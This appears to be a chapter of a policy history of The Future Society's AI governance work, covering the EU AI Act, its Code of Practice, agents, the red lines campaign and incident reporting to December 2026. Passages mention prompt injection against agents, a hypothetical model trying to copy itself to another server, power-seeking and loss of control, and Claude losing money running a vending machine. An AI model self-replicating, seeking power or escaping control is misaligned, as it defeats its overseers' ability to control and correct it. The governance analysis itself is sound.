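Some legal scholars object to the whole category. Elsewhere the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and imposes duties according to what a system is for. They argue that nobody can estimate either quantity for a general-purpose model, because it has no fixed purpose. In their view, this makes "systemic risk" a vague label for effects on society as a whole, and companies cannot tell what they must prevent. They add that politics determined the threshold, because France and Germany lobbied to keep their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha,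 below it.

The category departs from the Act's original logic, but that logic works badly for these models. Thousands of businesses may build products on one model, and only its developer can inspect the training data or retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares regulating the model to setting safety standards for an engine instead of certifying each car that uses it. A regulator also cannot wait for reliable statistics on a harm that might happen once and be catastrophic. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, and it helps explain why so much depended on the guidance written after the law passed.

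### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't explain how. The voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the law. The European think tank interface (2025) describes the Code as a compliance tool for the world's first binding requirements on safety evaluations and systemic risk assessments, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers that fail to meet these requirements risk fines and restrictions on selling in Europe.

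Independent experts drafted the Code in several rounds. The last round of comments began with the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Future Society responded with five recommendations in *Closing the Gap*. A change to the Code's wording at this stage could alter what a handful of developers do before they release a model.

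Civil society groups worried that the Code was getting weaker. The Ada Lovelace Institute said the drafters had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft, narrowing the range of risks covered and apparently weakening protections for whistleblowers. It welcomed one improvement, which made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from independent external assessment.

The final Code, published in July 2025, still requires external assessment for some models. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, welcomed this but asked for more detailed guidance on evaluations before and after release. Miailhe had called for outside audits in 2023, so the Code moved towards The Future Society's position. The Future Society cannot claim sole credit for the change, because several organisations wanted the same thing. The provision matters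 for safety because a company that tests its own model has a commercial reason to be satisfied with the results.

### AI agents under a law written before them

By 2025, The Future Society was asking whether the Act could deal with AI agents, which work with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) was the organisation's first analysis of the question. An agent is a general-purpose model with "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and act on the world, so the Act's rules for models and its rules for high-risk systems can both apply. The European Commission similarly considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, although the Act has no separate category for agents. Staes-Polet and his colleagues matched possible safeguards to particular articles of the Act and concluded that model providers carry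 a special responsibility.

A year later the organisation's view was more pessimistic. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, found that the law covers agents in principle but falls short in five areas:

- Performance. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that a correct answer exists. No single answer is correct when an agent allocates housing assistance and has to balance speed, fairness and the prevention of fraud.
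- Misuse. The Act lists familiar attacks, such as corrupting the training data. It does not list prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them.
- Privacy. The rules assume a fixed set of data that a company can check before launch, but an agent goes on collecting data as it works.
- Equity. Agents may mostly benefit people who can afford good ones, and the required assessments of fundamental rights leave out private employers' systems.
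- Oversight. The Act requires a stop button, but stopping an agent does not reverse a payment it has already made.

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic illustrates the first of these. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found products the staff wanted, but the business lost money because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An accuracy score would not have caught most of these decisions, and the failure appeared only over weeks of trading.

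Gardhouse and Oueslati asked for the technical standards for high-risk systems to cover agents explicitly. They also wanted the AI Office to tell model providers what the law expects of them, including which uses of their models in agents they should foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who is responsible when agents from different companies cause harm together.

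The last problem may be narrower than it sounds. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that many current products already coordinate several agents under one provider's control, so it is fairly clear whom a regulator should hold responsible. Responsibility is less clear when agents cross company boundaries. Gardhouse and colleagues also found that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, so the weakest rules are those for companies that build agents on someone else's model.

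### The 2026 amendments

The EU then postponed the rules for such companies. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 29 June the member states gave final approval to amendments that delayed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. In January 2024 The Future Society had called for "no further delay".

The postponement did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the law on which The Future Society had worked hardest. The choice to focus on Brussels therefore still looks reasonable for a group mainly concerned with a few frontier developers. The delay also gives the standards committees time to deal with agents, as Gardhouse and Oueslati wanted. Until the postponed rules apply, a company that builds a high-risk agent on another company's model has few duties of its own under the Act, so more depends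 on the model's developer.

The Act's effect also depends on the regulator. The Centre for Future Generations warned that unclear rules and a severe lack of enforcement capacity could turn it into a "paper tiger". Gardhouse and colleagues found that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee AI agents. Under the original timetable, the Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, a year after their duties began, so the first year was mostly a test of whether companies would comply without the threat of fines.

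## Summits, red lines and incident reporting, 2024 to 2026

The Future Society bases its international work on the premise that severe AI risks cross borders, so governments have to manage them together. For example, a developer can avoid the AI Act by keeping a dangerous model off the European market, but someone abroad can still use that model to attack a European power grid. The Future Society wants governments to agree on red lines, which are absolute prohibitions on certain AI behaviours or uses, and to warn each other about AI incidents. It also helps middle powers write strict rules for powerful systems. Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China with enough influence to shape international rules.

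A small nonprofit cannot summon governments to a negotiation, so The Future Society has mostly organized its work around meetings that others had scheduled. Governments began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The Future Society had an official role at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

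### Consulting the public for Paris

The Future Society ran a consultation for the Paris AI Action Summit with the university Sciences Po, the AI & Society Institute, France's National Digital Council and the online platform Make.org. Members of the public answered one question, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* By 4 November 2024, 11,661 people had made 649 proposals and cast 121,325 votes. Make.org's algorithm then grouped the most popular proposals into themes, using the votes and labels such as "Realistic" and "Nonsense!".

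Participants therefore did much more of the choosing than in the 2018 Global Civic Debate, which drew less than one vote per person.

The Future Society led the expert half. According to *Citizens and Experts Unite*, it asked more than 200 people from universities, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents how governments could carry out and coordinate new policies. It condensed the findings from both halves into five priority areas with specific deliverables for the summit, and summed up the message as "constructive vigilance". *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) lists risk thresholds, holding companies to their commitments, and giving civil society a say among the main concerns.

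France, the host, had widened the Paris summit's focus to innovation and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that researchers and companies had to use hotels around the city to present their work on security threats. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that many civil society groups were also extremely disappointed.

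*10 AI Governance Priorities*, written by four people, three of whom worked at The Future Society, gave a milder verdict. It credited the summit with launching the CurrentAI foundation, observatories to study AI's effects on work, and a ranking of models by energy use, but warned that major risks would probably go unchecked without enforceable rules. The successes all suited the host's agenda, while the consultation's concern with risk thresholds made no progress. Public participation strengthened The Future Society's claim to speak for others without giving the public any power over the agenda.

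### What 44 organisations wanted next

On the second day of the summit, 61 people at a side event proposed ways to fill the gaps in AI governance. The Future Society and the French think tank Renaissance Numérique reduced the proposals to ten and asked civil society organisations to rank them, and 44 replied. A first-place ranking earned ten points and a second-place ranking nine, and Jeanmaire and colleagues averaged the points.

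| Rank | Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding red lines for certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| 2 | Independent audits of general-purpose AI, with penalties for broken safety commitments | 6.52 |
| 3 | Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including from the Global South | 4.73 |
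| 6 | Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| 8 | "AI for Good" projects in fields such as health and climate | 3.77 |
| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| 10 | Regular AI Action Summits | 3.16 |

The organisers' claim of "overwhelming consensus" on binding measures is too strong. Red lines scored 7.25, equivalent to an average rank between third and fourth out of ten. The ten scores total about 49, but would total 55 if everyone had ranked every option, so some respondents must have left options out. The organisers call the sample modest, and they recruited it through civil society networks. The order is still informative, because respondents put enforcement at the top and more summits at the bottom a few days after attending or watching a summit. The Future Society's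 next two projects, on red lines and incidents, correspond to the options ranked first and third.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The red lines campaign began on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The Future Society led it with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed initially, and the number of organisations later passed 70. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* names the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and former Irish president Mary Robinson among the signatories. Armangau (2025) reported in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* that some European lawmakers also joined.

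The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It did not specify the red lines, though CoinGeek reported that the campaign's website gave examples without endorsing them, such as bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance. Leaving the red lines open probably helped the organisers collect signatures, since people who disagree about surveillance can still agree that some limits should exist. But it left governments to decide what to prohibit, which is the hardest part of the negotiation.

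### Definition, proof and enforcement

The campaigners' article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, explains what a usable red line needs. It separates limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what a system may do. For example, a ban on using AI for social scoring restricts the user, while a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon restricts the system, which must refuse to help, whatever the user types.

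The first requirement is a definition precise enough to test. The campaigners suggest that regulators describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then work through cases to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication is fairly easy to define, because a system has either copied itself without approval or it has not. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because an AI agent that requests more computing power may just need it to finish a task, or may be trying to gain influence.

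Developers would then have to prove before release that their system will stay on the right side of the line. The campaigners admit that for many of today's language models, developers "probably" cannot. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for proof, as a simple calculation shows. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

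which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a developer that runs a million tests without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A model that answers a billion requests a day could still cross the line 3,000 times a day. Attackers also don't pick their requests at random, since they search for the ones that work.

The most serious objection to red lines for AI behaviour is that if nobody can prove compliance, a strictly enforced red line amounts to a ban on releasing current models. The campaigners accept that consequence. They point out that a nuclear operator has to show an extremely low chance of an accident before it switches on a reactor, whether or not it yet knows how to build one that safe. Their position makes sense if the harm is irreversible. But governments that want the economic benefits of AI are unlikely to accept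 it and may prefer a weaker standard, such as passing an independent test.

### The Athens Roundtable

The Future Society tested these ideas at the Athens Roundtable, the conference it has held since 2019. By its fourth edition, at the European Parliament in Brussels in 2022, participants were focusing on how to implement and enforce rules. The seventh took place in London on 4 December 2025, with the OECD and UNESCO as partners. According to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), 140 people attended, including officials from the UN, NATO and the European Commission and a policy executive from Anthropic. The afternoon consisted of two closed sessions in which participants could speak without attribution.

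The session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, they raised all the severe risks on the organisation's list, such as loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. They also worried about human rights, justice, and AI systems that control critical infrastructure on their own.

To prevent loss of control, participants discussed banning systems that update their own parameters while in use, and denying advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. They recognized that any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary, because AI already helps to train and improve other AI. They also saw that a rule requiring a human to approve each military strike would be hard to check, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether the human thought about the decision or just pressed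 the button.

Participants broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred to add red lines to existing arrangements, such as public purchasing rules, sector-specific regulations and model laws that countries could adapt. For weapons of mass destruction, several wanted courts to apply the existing biological, chemical and nuclear treaties to AI. This plan is more realistic than a new treaty, but it is also slow and hard to reconcile with the Global Call's deadline, which was then about a year away.

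For verification, participants strongly supported compulsory testing by independent bodies before release. They also liked cryptographic commitments, in which a developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its records before launch. If the developer later altered the records, they would no longer match the fingerprint, which would expose the tampering. The method cannot show that the records were true in the first place.

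The London meeting was an official preparatory event for the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025). The Future Society also held events in New Delhi, and some of the same ideas came up in sessions run by others. At one of those sessions, speakers proposed transparent incident reporting and an international incident-response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. That session ended with a call to meet again at the UN General Assembly.

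Critics understandably call these meetings talk shops. A contributor to Just Security replies that dialogue cannot solve problems by itself, but that governments, companies and civil society need channels they trust before harder cases arrive. Participants in London suggested that regulators could begin by checking whether leading AI companies keep the voluntary safety commitments they made at the Seoul summit and the internal limits that several have since published.

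### Reporting incidents across borders

The other closed session covered incidents. Red lines and incident reports support each other, because reports show where harm is building up and whether anyone has crossed a line. The 36 experts found that most incidents become known through journalists, social media and lawsuits, often too late to stop the harm from spreading.

There is no shared definition of an AI incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* compares four definitions. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to another server and engineers stop it in time. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, would count this as a near-harm event. The OECD would call it a "hazard" but not an incident. It would not be a "serious incident" under the AI Act, which requires actual harm. California's law covers models that evade their developer's control, so whether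 it applies might depend on how far the model got.

The Future Society's proposals have four parts:

- Common reporting. Companies would have to report severe incidents and could report near misses voluntarily, in formats that work across countries.
- Secure sharing. A trusted intermediary would collect sensitive reports and pass on the lessons without naming companies, as similar centres already do in cybersecurity. Governments would assure companies that sharing safety information does not break competition law.
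- Early warning. Continued monitoring after release would pick up patterns that a single report cannot show.
- Coordinated response. Governments would decide in advance who takes charge, and rehearse. Companies would build "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it passes a set risk level, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

A shared system also needs a rule for when to involve other countries. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), including Caio Machado of The Future Society, found no working criteria and proposed their own framework. A companion article by Gomez and Machado, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, adds that a threshold is useless if nobody has the data to tell that an incident has crossed it. Machado also co-wrote The Future Society's May 2026 report on the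 subject. It proposes six pillars for cross-border incident infrastructure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026).

Incident reports prevent harm only if someone can act on them. The London participants pointed out that national AI safety institutes have the expertise to interpret the reports but no enforcement powers, while the regulators who have those powers often lack the expertise. The institutes also depend on companies to give them voluntary access to unreleased models, which they could lose if they started issuing fines. The proposed solution is for regulators to draw formally on the institutes' advice while keeping enforcement to themselves.

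### The case in Washington

In Washington, The Future Society has presented incident reporting as helpful to industry. In late 2025 it called for a national AI incident database, modelled on those for aviation accidents and faulty medical devices. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The proposal could build on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had already called for government and industry to include AI in their incident response plans.

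In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that sweeping reporting requirements would burden developers and yield little useful information, and that reports could lead to lawsuits. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. Caroline Jeanmaire, The Future Society's director of US AI governance, replied that a good system reduces legal risk, because a company that reports problems and fixes them can show in court that it acted reasonably.

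Jeanmaire's reply works for a company that fixes the problem, but if the company doesn't, the same report would show that it knew about it. The experts in London were less optimistic and listed legal liability among the reasons companies stay silent. Thierer and Jeanmaire disagree less about the scope of the rules than they seem to, since she would also make reporting compulsory only for grave events.

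### Middle powers and the two giants

The United States and China build the most powerful models, and Semafor doubted that either would slow down to adopt red lines. The London participants shared this worry and considered cooperation between the two countries a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control.

In a September 2026 memo, listed in its *Research and Insights*, The Future Society argues that middle powers outside the AI race can prepare for an agreement to slow AI development by developing the technology to verify it. Rivals are more likely to sign if each can check that the other is keeping the agreement. In another paper, George Gor of The Future Society and Kofi Yeboah of Mozilla use the example of AI-enabled weapons in Africa to show how buyers can test suppliers' claims. The Future Society has also urged Canada to include AI agents in its emergency planning.

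In April 2026 Britain said it would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, after other governments took an interest in its testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A crisis could speed up such cooperation, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how one could bring about global coordination. Chatham House also notes that some international bodies can write emergency protocols without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

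These preparations are sensible and would be useful even if no treaty followed. But having verification tools does not make governments willing to use them. Middle powers can share warnings and set conditions for what they buy, but they cannot inspect an American or Chinese data centre without permission.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In July 2026, all UN members met in Geneva for their first dedicated discussion of AI governance, as the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) notes. Costa Rica proposed that countries make their incident reports compatible before the next dialogue in 2027, according to a United Nations transcript.

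In September, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it at first, and by early November its backers had grown to 30 countries and the EU. They called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call is close to what The Future Society had been asking for, but it contains no rules itself. The Future Society responded with five recommendations, the first of which was to agree on verifiable rules.

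France followed in November with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, The Future Society's partner in the red lines campaign, said the call lacked enforcement power.

The Global Call's signatories wanted an enforceable agreement by the end of the year, and none of this amounts to one. On 1 December, EU ministers were still asking for a global pact on AI safety, according to BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*. The last meeting on The Future Society's list of opportunities for 2026 was the G20 summit in Miami, scheduled for 14 and 15 December.
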